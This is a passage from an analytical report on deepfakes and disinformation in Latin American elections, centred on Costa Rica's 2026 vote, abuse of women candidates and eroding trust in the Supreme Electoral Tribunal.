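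A list of fakes also can't measure the second harm she described, the loss of trust in genuine recordings. To test that, researchers would need to find out whether voters had started to dismiss real evidence.

International IDEA (which has no connection with Grupo IDEA) published a study of Latin America by Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*. They expect AI to worsen the region's existing problems with how people create, select and spread information. They found that its effect on elections was limited so far but growing, with fakes disproportionately targeting women and LGBTQIA+ candidates.

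The choice of targets points to a harm missing from Chinchilla's 2019 article, which was concerned with what the audience believes. A fake sexual image can humiliate a candidate even when every viewer knows it is false, and the candidate may campaign less or leave politics. Neither issuing a correction nor teaching voters to spot fakes repairs that harm. The pledge that the Kofi Annan Commission endorsed comes closer because it covers fake nude images, but it applies only to those who sign it.

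Chinchilla has herself been a target of online abuse. Before Costa Rica's 2026 election, an analysis of comments about political figures placed her third, with 52 percent of them negative and 33 percent classed as digital violence, according to a press article in the files of INAMU, the country's National Women's Institute. Claudia Dobles, a presidential candidate, came first and the legislator Pilar Cisneros second. The figures measure hostile comments, which people can write without AI.

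### Costa Rica and its election authority

Costa Rica elected Laura Fernández president in February 2026. Concern about AI had started well before the campaign. In QCostarica's *Artificial intelligence could taint Costa Rica's 2026 elections*, Gabriel Silva, a specialist in AI and cybersecurity, recommended public education and said that everyone involved would have to refute false messages promptly. The same article reported that electoral law gave the Supreme Electoral Tribunal (TSE) no way to punish even trolls, people who post to provoke or harass. If so, the TSE would have had to rely largely on persuasion to counter a deepfake posted by an ordinary account.

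Corrections persuade people only if they trust the source, and some people had been undermining that trust for several years. Proledi, a University of Costa Rica programme on freedom of expression, reported in *Democracia en Riesgo* (2025) that people had fabricated opinion polls in recent elections and tried to sow doubt about the integrity and impartiality of the election authorities. Proledi considered these attacks severe and cited a warning that the TSE's president, Eugenia Zamora Chavarría, gave at the close of the municipal elections. Other material stigmatised public officials and oversight bodies, or was meant to discourage people from attending the Diversity March.

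Proledi published this in November 2025, so it describes conditions at the start of the campaign and can't show what happened on election day. None of these methods needs AI. A fabricated poll requires only a few invented numbers, and a rumour about biased officials needs no picture. Generative AI could make both look more professional, but the attack on the TSE was already under way.

A deepfake also doesn't have to be very good to persuade a voter who already thinks the TSE is biased. Suppose a fake recording appears in which an election official admits to changing the count. The TSE is best placed to disprove it because it holds the tally sheets, but that voter will discount its denial and may even take a quick denial as a sign of guilt.

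In her late 2025 essay, Chinchilla described "unprecedented attacks on the separation of powers" and weakened institutions in Costa Rica, though she didn't mention the TSE. She presented the country as proof that even a long democratic record guarantees nothing.
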